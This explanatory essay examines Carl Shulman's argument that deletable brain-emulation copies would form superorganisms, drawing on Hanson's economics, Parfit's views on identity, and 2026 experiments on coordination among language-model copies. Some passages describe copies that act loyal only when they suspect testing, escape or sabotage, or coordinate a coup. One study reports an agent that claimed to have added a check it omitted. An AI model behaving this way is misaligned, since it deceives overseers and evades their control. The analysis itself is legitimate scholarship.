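# Carl Shulman's argument that copied brain emulations would form superorganisms

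## What did Shulman claim, and what does the claim assume?

A whole brain emulation, which does not yet exist, would be software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's mental work. In 2010 Carl Shulman, an independent scholar supported by the Singularity Institute (a research nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), published *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Shulman argued that once people could copy such software, competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. He called these groups superorganisms and thought they could eventually make up most of the emulation population. He also argued that their discipline would make it easier to set up a world government, including a very bad one, and would help to solve coordination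 problems that now look hopeless.

Much of the economics in Shulman's argument comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had been writing about copied minds since 1994. Hanson had already described a labour market full of copies, and Shulman added a claim about which copies would outcompete the others.

### Copies and saved states

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described how to make a brain emulation. Researchers first learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, change state in response to their neighbours. They then take one brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and simulate all the units together on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the simulation responds to inputs much as the original brain would. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without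 understanding the program. So emulations might arrive even if nobody knows how to design a mind from scratch. Hanson first called them uploads and later "ems".

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on a person's diary, which can write in the person's style but will most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. Shulman's definition is looser and requires only that an emulation reliably mimic the brain's behaviour. But his argument depends on copies keeping the original's loyalties in situations where nobody has yet seen them act, and a program that only mimics behaviour gives little assurance of that.

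Zanichelli and colleagues describe complete wiring maps of adult fruit fly brains, but no recording in any animal that captures individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons at once. After a new map of a male fly's central nervous system set off a wave of "virtual fly" videos, Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", because the map counts the connections between neurons but leaves out much else, including how strong each connection is. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

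If brain emulation works, an emulation is a very large set of numbers that a computer keeps updating. Pausing the updates and writing the numbers to storage creates a saved state, a snapshot of the mind at one moment, including its memories, mood and half-finished thoughts. If the original crashes, starting the snapshot restores it. The same snapshot can also be started a thousand times, which creates a thousand minds that have the same memories and, for an instant, want the same things. They then diverge as their experiences differ. Deleting one of them frees its hardware for another.

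Nobody has to raise or train a copy, either. As Hanson noted, a copy can start work at once, so the population can grow as fast as factories make the hardware and somebody pays for it.

### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and is considering whether to allow a copy. The copy will have to earn enough to support itself, and perhaps to repay a loan for its hardware. The first copy, and each one after it, is worth making if the going wage more than covers these costs.

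In a made-up example, clients spend $400,000 a day on contract law whatever the price, and the hardware, power and bandwidth for one emulated lawyer initially rent for $20 a day.

| Emulated lawyers | Daily wage of each | Daily rent for each | Gain from one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $400 | $20 | $380 |
| 4,000 | $100 | $21 | $79 |
| 8,000 | $50 | $22 | $28 |
| 16,000 | $25 | $25 | $0 |

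As the number of lawyers grows, the wage falls because they share the same fees, and the rent slowly rises because they all need machines to run on. Copying stops when the wage equals the rent. This is the emulation subsistence wage, which just covers what an emulation needs to run. A human lawyer would struggle to live on it, and Shulman expected wages for most jobs to drop below human subsistence. People who own hardware, or shares in the firms that lend to emulations, could still grow richer, since in Hanson's account total wealth rises while wages fall.

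Hanson conceded that most people who would make good emulations would refuse to work at subsistence level, but only a few need to accept. If nearly every emulated lawyer declines to be copied for less than $60 a day and a few accept $25, those few get copied until they fill the profession. Hanson's only condition is that there are too many of them to conspire to keep their wages up. A large share of all contract lawyers might then be copies of the one person who minded low pay least.

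Shulman's argument starts from the bottom row of the table, where an ordinary emulation earns $25, just enough to cover its costs. Suppose a new lineage does 10 percent more work on the same hardware. Each member earns $27.50, so its backers can offer more than $25 for a machine and still profit. They keep making copies, which drives up the rent until the ordinary emulations can't pay it and stop running. In a less crowded market, the same edge would only bring the lineage a somewhat higher income. Shulman held that emulations willing to be deleted would have an edge far larger than 10 percent, because their owners could always restart them from copies saved at their best moments.

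Hanson came close to this argument in 1994. In his scenario, some copies, made as a gamble, would run out of money and face "eviction" from their hardware. Many people would refuse such a gamble because they would see eviction as death. Others would see it as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party, and Hanson expected evolution to favour that view. But in his account selection favours whatever brings a lineage the best long-run financial return, whereas Shulman's winners also share aims, for which they sacrifice themselves.

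### How fast would the economy grow?

Shulman wrote that emulations might double the size of economies "every few weeks or less", and attributed this estimate to standard economic models. But Hanson's papers contain two quite different estimates.

The work that Shulman cites at that point is by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It takes a textbook growth model and lets computers do two things: help human workers, as they do now, and replace them. Under steady growth, output then rises at the rate

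g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, h the growth rate of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights α, β and γ measure how much labour, ordinary capital and computers each contribute to production. Hanson picked cautious values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology improving by 1 percent a year, population growing by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes p about 35 percent. These values give growth of 4.3 percent a year and a doubling time of 16 years, similar to the actual world economy.

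Then machines become able to do human work. Labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers, so α drops to zero and γ rises to 0.27. A quarter of the production formula now depends on hardware whose price falls by 35 percent a year, instead of a population growing at 1.5 percent a year. Growth jumps to 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. Wages fall in step with computer prices, because investors put money into machine workers until the machines pay no better than any other computer.

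A doubling time of eighteen months is very fast by historical standards, but much slower than a few weeks. Raising the weights by a fifth shortens it to just under six months, and keeping a small share of jobs for humans lengthens it to 27 months. Hanson also tried a variant in which technology improves with accumulated experience. In that variant, once machines take over even a little of labour's weight, growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. Hanson set it aside to stay conservative.

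The doubling time of weeks comes from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and found three eras of steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial era is heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each new era grew roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the one before. If another era speeds up growth by one of the same factors, output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

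This figure is extrapolated from three ratios, one of which compares the growth of the early human population with the growth of animal brains over the preceding half-billion years. The figure also depends on the curve chosen. In the same paper, a plain sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7), but it puts the next doubling time anywhere between two and a half weeks and four years. Hanson wrote in the abstract of a later version that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. The extrapolation isn't about brain emulation, since it estimates how fast growth would be in the next era, if there is one, without identifying a cause.

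Shulman's argument about wages does not depend on how fast the economy doubles, since emulations without a competitive advantage lose their hardware whether that takes two weeks or two years. The doubling time matters for his argument about rivalry between countries, in which a nation that permits superorganisms is supposed to pull ahead before others can respond. If two countries start at equal size and double every two and every four weeks, the faster one is about 90 times as large after six months. If they double every 18 and every 36 months, a gap that wide takes nearly twenty years to open, and the slower country has plenty of time to change its laws.

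### What makes a group a superorganism

Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that share aims and are "ready to individually sacrifice themselves" for them. Each member would therefore accept its own deletion if that advanced the group's aims.

Emulations don't form a superorganism just because they descend from one scanned person. Hanson calls such a group a copy clan, and its members can be in conflict. If a man badly wants to go on living, each of a thousand copies of him will be self-concerned. It will resist deletion and would rather another copy be deleted. Hanson also observed in 1994 that some families of copies might be very loyal, "while others might fight constantly".

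Shulman groups emulation superorganisms with multicellular bodies and insect colonies because in each case the pressure toward self-sacrifice grows with the benefits of cooperation. That seems right, but the comparison misleads about why members would sacrifice themselves. In bodies and colonies, the reason is kinship. An ant that dies defending its nest acts on an inherited instinct, which persists because the queen keeps producing relatives that carry the same genes. The cells of a body share nearly all their genes, and most die without descendants while the egg and sperm cells pass those genes on. Two copies of a selfish person are more closely related than any two ants, but this doesn't make them willing to sacrifice themselves for each other, because copying preserves the person's whole outlook at the time of the scan. Each copy is at first willing to die for whatever the original was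 willing to die for.

Shulman says the basis of this willingness "is not essential" and offers several possibilities. One is the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. On this view, if a copy from last night carries on, deletion erases only a day's memories. Another is devotion. A soldier who would die once for her country might do it a hundred million times, so long as other copies take up her projects. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might agree to make way for whichever emulation will do more good.

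As evidence that such people exist, Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. As Shulman admits, the question concerns a successor, not a copy running alongside the original. Answering a survey is also different from consenting to one's own deletion. The argument probably survives both problems, for the reason Hanson gave about wages: sponsors choose whom to scan and copy, so they need only a handful of sincere volunteers. But those volunteers must stay sincere after they wake up as software, which is much harder to know in advance.

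### A conditional argument

Shulman first presented a broader version of the idea in a seminar at the Oxford Martin School on 27 January 2010. The seminar abstract, Shulman (2010), *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, covers "intelligent software programs" in general, whether or not they copy a human brain. The later paper on superorganisms keeps much of the abstract's wording but narrows the subject to programs that closely emulate brains. Shulman ends the paper by calling it "a very brief sketch", and it contains no formal model of its own.

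Early readers on the web forum LessWrong admired the paper. One of them, in a 2011 post that shares its title, was mystified that Hanson had been writing about the economics of uploads without mentioning it. Hanson responded that October. In the thread that followed, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* (2011), a commenter objected that both writers assumed emulations would matter to the economy, when by then other kinds of machine would be doing most of the thinking. Someone writing in the first person, apparently Shulman, replied that he did not presume emulation would come first and thought "that it probably won't". He explained that the paper worked out what would follow if it did, and that some of its points applied to other cases.

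The paper makes a conditional argument rather than a forecast. It assumes that emulations arrive, that they become cheap enough to replace human workers, and that no better machine has already taken those jobs. For the arrival of emulations, Shulman relied on a 2008 roadmap whose estimates allowed for them by the middle of this century. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". The paper also assumes that owners are free to copy and delete emulations. Shulman expected national bans to give way under competition from countries without them, unless a single worldwide authority enforced the restrictions.

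Parts of Shulman's argument also apply to other software. Any program can be saved, copied and deleted, and the wage argument works for any program that can do a human job. But the appeal to Parfit and the soldier concerns what human beings might bring themselves to accept.

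## Why would emulations willing to be deleted outcompete the rest?

People work much better at some hours than at others. They get tired, bored and distracted, and they don't work while asleep. An emulation's productivity would vary in the same way, but its owner could save its state regularly and pick the snapshot from when it was working best. Shulman proposed starting a copy of that snapshot for each short job, deleting the copy when the job is done, and using the hardware to run a fresh copy for the next one. He thought this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

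### What one machine produces in a day

As an illustration, a self-concerned emulation might have a machine to itself and work 8 hours in every 24, at 70 percent of its peak on average. It also occupies the machine while it sleeps and relaxes, so the machine yields 5.6 units a day, where one unit is an hour's work at peak. Copies that start at peak and run for an hour each can fill all 24 hours and yield 24 units, or 18 if each spends its first 15 minutes reading up on the job.

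| What runs on the machine | Units per day |
|---|---|
| One self-concerned emulation, working 8 hours | 5.6 |
| One self-concerned emulation, working 12 hours | 8.4 |
| Hourly peak copies, no briefing | 24 |
| Hourly peak copies, 15 minutes of briefing | 18 |
| Hourly peak copies, 30 minutes of briefing | 12 |
| Hourly peak copies, 45 minutes of briefing | 6 |

In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an emulation economy, Hanson (2016) thought the 12-hour day likely. He also estimated that short-lived copies, which he called "spurs", would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The table gives a similar result, since 18 and 24 units are about 2.1 and 2.9 times 8.4.

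The size of this advantage depends on how long each copy takes to brief. A lawyer can pick up a standard lease in minutes, but taking over a lawsuit in its third year means learning thousands of pages. For longer jobs, Shulman suggested briefing one copy, saving it, and starting many copies from that snapshot, each to do a short piece of the work. That works if the pieces are independent. If each hour's work builds on the results of the last, every new copy has to catch up first, and once that takes 46 minutes of the hour, the lead over the 8-hour worker is gone. Hanson noted that spurs also lose the chance to learn from their tasks. A lineage could keep one long-running member that does learn and take new snapshots from it, though that member would need time to sleep.

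In a crowded market, a machine running peak copies, which produces 18 units of work a day, would displace one running a self-concerned emulation, which produces 5.6. In the earlier example, 16,000 emulated lawyers shared fees of $400,000 a day, so each earned $25, exactly the rent of a machine. At 5.6 units each, they were selling legal work for about $4.46 a unit. The first machine to run peak copies would take in $80 a day and cost $25. Its backers would add more machines, and the price of legal work would fall until 18 units brought in only the rent. By then peak copies would run on all 16,000 machines and a unit would sell for $1.39. A self-concerned lawyer could earn $7.78 a day at that price and would still owe $25. Those with savings could keep running for a while, but Shulman limited his claim to emulations that depend on wages.

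The copies' willingness matters even though the owner controls the machine, because a self-concerned copy that knows it has an hour left has little reason to spend it drafting contracts. It would prefer to escape, as Shulman put it, and if it can't, it may stall, bargain or do the job badly. Forcing it to work means paying for guards. Forced labour isn't very profitable anyway when free workers earn little more than their hardware costs, a point Hanson made about emulation slavery.

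Owners could weaken the pressure for deletion, though, by cheaply retiring each hourly copy to a slower speed. Hanson expected the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, down to at least a millionth of human speed. A machine that turns out 24 retirees a day would take 114 years to produce a million of them, and running them all at a millionth of human speed would cost as much as running one extra machine. But each retiree would need 114 years to live through an hour, and Hanson warned that the emulation civilization might not stay stable long enough for slow retirees to experience much. Retirees would fare better at a thousandth of human speed, but they would fill a whole machine after only six weeks. Some emulations that would fight deletion might still accept such terms, which would give their backers much of the gain from peak-state copying without having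 to find anyone willing to die.

### Experiments on copies

Copying an emulation in its peak state raises output once. Shulman expected larger gains from experiments whose results accumulate. An owner could train thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them, use the best performers as templates for the next round, and delete the others to free their hardware.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the effects of training methods follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent of output, and that the tests measure them perfectly. The best of 1,000 methods would then beat the average by about 16 percent, and the best of a million by about 24 percent. Using a thousand times as many copies would therefore increase the gain by only half, whereas ten rounds of testing with a 16 percent gain each would raise output more than fourfold. This optimistically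 assumes that the gains don't shrink from one round to the next.

The same procedure could test changes to the emulation software that mimic drugs, brain surgery or altered genes. Shulman expected most of these changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive. In 1994, Hanson had described a nastier version, in which investors repeatedly experiment on emulations from the same starting point, using the equivalent of drugs "or even torture" to change what they want. He did not advocate this and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thought someone would do it if it worked.

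A lineage stays ahead for longer if its discoveries don't work on other emulations. A teaching method that suits every human brain would soon spread to rivals, but one that exploits a quirk of one person's brain would help only copies of that person, so their lineage would keep its lead and could build on it. Shulman concluded that the more idiosyncratic the discoveries are, the greater the cumulative advantage of superorganisms. He did not estimate how idiosyncratic they would be, and nobody can test this until brain emulations exist.

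### Testing loyalty and keeping it fixed

The results of testing an emulation's saved state apply to every copy started from it, at least for a while, whereas an employer who tests a human recruit learns about only one person, who may change by next year. Shulman imagined exhaustive psychological tests, staged temptations and direct inspection of the running software. Since each test can start from the same saved state, the emulation never remembers earlier tests and can't learn how to pass them.

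An emulation can still guess that it is being tested. Hanson expected emulations to spend some of their time in simulations they could not tell from reality, and so to behave especially loyally in odd situations. An employer might be content with that, since an emulation that always suspected a test would always behave well. But the employer would learn little about how it would act if it felt sure that nobody was watching.

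Copies also change after the test. Hanson suggested in 1994 that each member of a family of a million copies may try hard to differ from the others, including in its values. Peak-state copying already provides Shulman's remedy for this value drift, because each member consents to deletion after a limited time and a fresh copy of the tested state replaces it. But if a lineage resets its members every hour to prevent nearly all drift, they also gain almost no experience. *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's 2011 reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, raised this problem. It argued that copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned, and that the single copy that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

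### Who keeps the profit from a better emulation?

Experiments cost money, and competition can eliminate the return. In the contract-law example, the lineage that ended up on all 16,000 machines earned $25 on each and paid $25 in rent, which left nothing to repay the cost of developing it. If it had stopped at 6,000 machines, it would have sold 108,000 units a day at $3.70 each. A self-concerned lawyer could earn $20.74 at that price, slightly less than the rent of about $21.50, so the ordinary lawyers would still have had to leave. The lineage would have taken in the whole $400,000, paid $129,000 in rent and kept $271,000 a day.

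That profit lasts only as long as nobody makes extra copies. Shulman thought patents and copyrights would protect it poorly, because labour makes up a much larger share of business costs than any software does today, so people would be more tempted to pirate an emulation. Any self-concerned copy could also gain by leaving and making copies of itself. Members of a superorganism would choose not to do this, and the group could spend the profit on further experiments.

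Hanson had already suggested that some copy families would centralize decisions about how many copies to make, to control prices. He had also warned that pirates who steal a single copy might run millions more and torture them into working. A loyal copy may refuse to work for a thief, but a thief who owns the hardware can do anything to it that a legitimate experimenter can. Hanson pointed out in his reply on Overcoming Bias that emulations would need property rights against such outsiders however loyal they were to each other. Shulman's point about restraint applies to leaks from within the group, where it seems strong.

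### Who would agree to it?

The first way Shulman suggests an emulation could become willing to be deleted is by holding Parfit's view of survival. The survey Shulman cited asked about one of Parfit's cases, the body-copying machine or teletransporter. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit had the copy wake up on Mars. He wrote that some people regard this as merely the fastest way to travel, while others think the traveller would be making a terrible mistake.

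Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, reported a second survey they ran in 2020. Opinion in comparable departments had changed little since the 2009 survey that Shulman used, PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*. The share answering "survival" went from 36.2 to 36.0 percent, and the share answering "death" went from 31.1 to 34.3 percent. Among the wider group of philosophers surveyed in 2020, 40.1 percent answered "death" and 35.2 percent answered "survival".

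They also asked whether a person survives when a digital emulation replaces the brain, which is much closer to Shulman's subject. 54.2 percent chose death and 27.5 percent chose survival. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.65, but some philosophers who expect to survive the teletransporter seem to doubt that they would survive an upload. This suggests that most philosophers would not volunteer for uploading as a way to stay alive.

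But Parfit thought that a person could fail to survive and lose almost nothing, so survival isn't quite the question that matters. The traveller on Mars is a descendant, who remembers everything up to the moment of stepping into the machine. When an owner deletes an hourly copy and starts another from the same snapshot, the new copy is a sibling and remembers nothing of the deleted copy's hour.

In the Branch-Line Case in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a scanner that creates a replica on Mars but leaves the original alive on Earth. The original will die of a heart attack within a few days, while the replica will live for another forty years. The two can talk, and the replica feels nothing when the original pinches himself, so they are plainly two people. Parfit nevertheless denied that the original's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death. When Parfit (1987) returned to the case,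 the replica offered to raise the original's children and write the book he had planned, and Parfit called the prospect "about as good as ordinary survival".

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out Parfit's supporting analogy. Someone takes a pill that will put them to sleep in an hour and erase their memory of the second half of that hour. The person who wakes up will remember nothing of the second half-hour, yet during it most people would still care about that person as themselves. This is close to Hanson's comparison of eviction with a forgotten party. The notes also give an objection, that the person who wakes up *is* the one who took the pill, which may be why they care. Even if the two cases are alike, the analogy shows only that people should treat them alike, which they could do by worrying more about the pill.

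Philosophers still disagree about whether Parfit's view covers siblings, meaning copies of the same person. According to *Fission, sameness, and survival*, the psychological relation that Parfit cared about also holds between the two branches of a duplicated person, which is a problem for his account of survival. An emulation that accepted that the relation holds between branches could regard its sibling as a continuation of itself. *You Survive Teletransportation* argues that people do survive it, but adds that the same argument may leave them with little self-interested reason to care about surviving, and an emulation that believed this would be easy to recruit into a superorganism whose members accept deletion.

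Shulman's other routes don't depend on an emulation believing that it will survive deletion. A soldier who would give her life for her country believes that she will die, and so does a consequentialist who accepts deletion to make room for a more useful emulation. Bourget and Chalmers found that 30.6 percent of philosophers accept or lean toward consequentialism, though probably far fewer have considered giving up their lives on those grounds.

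Shulman also argued that willingness to be deleted could spread even if emulations started out selfish. Suppose emulation A is about to split into B and C. A cares only about its own future selves, and equally about both. If B and C each care only about themselves, they may fight over a machine that one of them could use better. A therefore does best, by its own standards, if it can train B and C to care about each other. This argument works only at the moment of splitting. If the training fails and B later splits into D and E, B will want them to care about each other but will have no reason to make them care about C. A large group with common loyalties therefore has to establish them before the first split, or start from someone who already has them.

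Recruiters don't need a typical person. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected most wages to go to about a thousand copy clans. If one adult in a thousand were good enough at the work, one in a thousand were sincerely willing, and the two traits were unrelated, five billion adults would still include 5,000 candidates. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), asked why owners with such a choice would copy anyone but humble workaholics who are content to serve. Some groups are also far more comfortable with uploading than philosophers are. Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* covered people interested in having their bodies preserved at death for later revival. It asked about a future upload descended from the respondent rather than a sibling copy, and 43 percent said they cared as much about their uploaded self in 200 years as about themselves today, which the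 survey's author found baffling.

I find it easy to believe in enough people who would shrug off a lost hour.

 

Devotion to a group is much rarer than willingness to be deleted. An emulation that treats deletion as forgetting could be entirely selfish and still do well in the contract-law market, so the worked example favours short-lived copies whether or not they share any aims. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that there could be some selection for emulations that peacefully accept an end fixed in advance by contract, but probably much less than would be needed to produce loyal devotion to a superorganism.

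### Could a country opt out?

A government could ban the practice, but Shulman doubted that a national ban would last. The ban might be hard to enforce without emulated police, and the country would give up output that its rivals kept. Clients in that country could also send their legal work abroad, unless the ban covered imports. Other countries might then drop their bans to keep up, or a permissive country might become strong enough to spread its values, by force if necessary. Shulman made an exception for a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

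Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay emulations. He also argued that a later transition would probably be more sudden because the supporting technology would be more mature. In 2016 he still thought strong global coordination could limit copying, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage.

How much a ban hurts a country depends on which advantage the country gives up. Going from 5.6 to 18 units is worth about 1.7 doublings of output. A country that bans peak-state copying therefore falls less than a month behind if economies double every two weeks, and about two and a half years behind if they double every 18 months. The gap doesn't have to keep widening in either case. Better workers might also speed up growth by building machines faster, but Hanson based his estimate of the doubling time partly on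 how long factories take to duplicate their own mass, and argued that faster minds alone would not raise growth much. A country could perhaps tolerate a fixed lag, but it would be much harder to tolerate falling further behind every year because a rival's experiments keep producing better workers. Shulman's case against national bans therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

### Does deletion wrong the copies?

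Shulman left open whether emulations have mental states. The answer doesn't affect the competitive argument, which depends only on how copies behave, but it greatly changes the moral stakes. If the contract lawyers in the example ran on 16,000 machines and were replaced by new copies every hour, there would be 384,000 deletions a day, or about 140 million a year. If emulations feel nothing, these deletions harm nobody. If they feel what people feel and each deletion is a death, this one profession would account for more than twice as many deaths each year as humans now suffer from all causes. On Parfit's view, each deletion would instead amount to forgetting an hour.

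The copies' consent does less to justify deleting them than it seems to. Each copy starts out remembering the original's agreement, but Shulman also proposed using the training experiments to strengthen the motives behind that agreement. If an owner keeps the copies that agree and deletes those that refuse, the unanimous consent of the rest is poor evidence that deletion does them no wrong. A copy might also change its mind before it is deleted, and the arrangement depends on nobody being obliged to respect that change.

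Parfit's view doesn't excuse suffering, either. A peak copy that wakes rested, works well for an hour and stops may have a pleasant enough existence, and Hanson thought that an emulation world would be good by utilitarian standards partly because productive people are happier. But a copy that an experiment drives insane suffers while it runs, whatever the other copies do later. Someone who regards deletion as forgetting could therefore support a law that allowed hourly copies and banned the damaging experiments. Those who kept such a law would be at a disadvantage, because a rival that allowed the experiments could pull steadily ahead.

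## Do groups of copies need shared values, and how large would they grow?

Hanson agreed with Shulman that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war. But in his October 2011 reply on Overcoming Bias, he disputed that emulations need shared values to get most of those gains. He also doubted that shared values would hold together groups anywhere near the size of a civilization.

### Contracts instead of loyalty

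Hanson pointed out that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough food, and that those who used their land well often drove out those who didn't. Farmers did not need to share any aims for this to happen. Emulations have a further advantage, because they can settle the terms of a life before it starts. Before making a copy, an emulation agrees that the copy will start with certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay to run, and the copy remembers agreeing to this.

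The same kind of contract covers the hourly copies in the contract-law example. If selfish lawyers agree to end after an hour, their machine produces 18 units of work a day, as much as a machine running a superorganism's copies and over three times the 5.6 units of a self-concerned lawyer without such a contract. This removes the superorganism's biggest advantage, and it then wins only if loyalty costs less than enforcing contracts. The table uses made-up costs and a price of $1.39 a unit, at which 18 units just cover the $25 rent.

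| What runs on the machine | Units per day | Daily earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Self-concerned emulation, working 8 hours | 5.6 | $7.78 |
| Contract copies, free to enforce | 18 | $25.00 |
| Contract copies, enforcement costs 5 percent of output | 17.1 | $23.75 |
| Superorganism copies, loyalty is free | 18 | $25.00 |
| Superorganism copies, loyalty costs 10 percent of output | 16.2 | $22.50 |

In a crowded market, small differences in cost decide the outcome. Contract copies with a 5 percent enforcement cost fall $1.25 short of the rent and lose their machines if the superorganism's loyalty is free, but they drive out the superorganism if its loyalty costs 10 percent.

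Hanson argued that genetic and cultural evolution has long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. But evolution shaped people to live among others with different genes, where someone who gave up everything for the team tended to leave fewer descendants than a teammate who held back. Copies of one person don't face that disadvantage, so the level of loyalty that suits them may be well above the ordinary human level. Owners could also look for someone who is already unusually loyal, but they might have few people to choose from. If only one adult in a million were devoted enough, the earlier pool of 5,000 candidates would shrink to about five.

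A contract can't easily make a selfish copy work carefully in its last hour, when it has nothing left to gain or lose. One remedy would be to promise copies retirement at a very low running speed if their work passes inspection. This would give even a selfish copy a reason to be careful, and it would be cheap by Hanson's estimate of running costs.

In Hanson's 2016 forecast, most emulations at any one time are temporary copies, but there are no superorganisms. Most members of the leading copy clans are comfortable splitting off a copy for a few hours' work, after which the copy ends or retires to a much slower speed. They see the choice to end as a question of whether they want to remember the work. Hanson thus accepted much of Shulman's argument about deletion and productivity but rejected the idea that copies would be devoted to a common cause.

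That devotion would still help where courts can't, and Shulman named two such areas, protection against piracy and political action. In the earlier example, a lineage that limited itself to 6,000 machines made a profit of $271,000 a day, or about $45 a machine. A member that secretly left and rented its own machine could make $45 a day, plus another $45 for each copy it made, until the price fell. Its contract would forbid this, but someone would have to find the member, perhaps in a country whose courts had no interest in the case.

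Hanson thought it would cost little to apply property rights within a lineage, since emulations need them against outsiders anyway. He is probably right about the cost of courts and police, but a member that wants to defect already has a copy to run, whereas an outsider would have to steal one first. In the 2016 forecast, clans are legally liable for what their members do, which gives each clan a reason to watch for leaks even if its members feel no devotion. Liability works only if a government can make the clan pay.

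Political promises are even harder to enforce, since no court will punish someone for breaking a promise to join a coup. A thousand selfish copies might all gain from seizing a ministry, but each would prefer that the others took the risk. Members who cared only about the group's success would not have this reason to hold back. Countries at war face the same problem because no court has authority over them.

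### Do shared aims produce coordinated action?

Hanson wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", since the parties also need to know what the others are doing. For example, two lawyers who want only to win the same case can both draft the same motion and forget the witness list.

In 2016, Hanson described a partial remedy available to copies. One emulation plans the project and then splits, so every copy remembers the whole plan and can carry out a part of it. If the copies also share aims, they have little reason to lie to each other about how the work is going. But the plan goes out of date as they learn new things, and then they have to coordinate as any other group would.

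Experiments with language models suggest how this can go wrong, because researchers can run several copies of one model with the same goal. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off as a signal. The other player sees the light and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, but the players have never agreed on what the light means. The first player can also give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees the pair a net gain of 5.

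GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75 percent of the time, but only about 5 percent of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical instance of itself. It turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. It behaved as if its copy would know what the light meant, although it had no consistent convention of its own. Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself, because it always used the light to mean a cat. Greater capability did not reliably help, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

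Copies do better when success means making the same choice. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, ran about 53,000 one-round games in which copies of a model could not communicate but knew they were all the same model. A score of 0 meant doing no better than the worst symmetric equilibrium, a standard benchmark for players who choose independently, and a score of 1 meant the best possible joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. Several smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, in games where the players had to choose different actions, because identical reasoning tended to lead both copies to the same choice.

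Almost every model scored below 0 in almost every kind of game when two teams of two or three players each played each other with three possible actions. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost. In the two-player games, they told each copy to maximize its own reward, so those results are more about copies that think alike than copies that share an aim.

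The 2026 experiment in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* found that most models, after learning they were facing an identical copy, agreed with it more often when the task was to agree and less often when the task was to differ.

Communication doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents running the same model on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could message each other at any time. They succeeded only if their combined code passed the tests for both features. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

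Messages made the agents less likely to edit the same lines in conflicting ways, but had no significant effect on how often they succeeded. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Another agent promised to add a check and reported that it had, but left it out. When the researchers read 50 failed runs, they attributed 42 percent of the failures to agents ignoring what their partner had told them, 32 percent to broken commitments and 26 percent to poor communication. Neither agent stood to gain from its partner's failure, so these are failures of the kind Hanson described.

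How well a team performs also depends on the type of work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budget. Team results ranged from 80.8 percent above the single agent, on financial analysis that divides into separate parts, to 70 percent below, on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator that checked the work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which collects more than 1,600 annotated records from seven multi-agent systems, also notes that the gains from such systems on popular benchmarks are often minimal.

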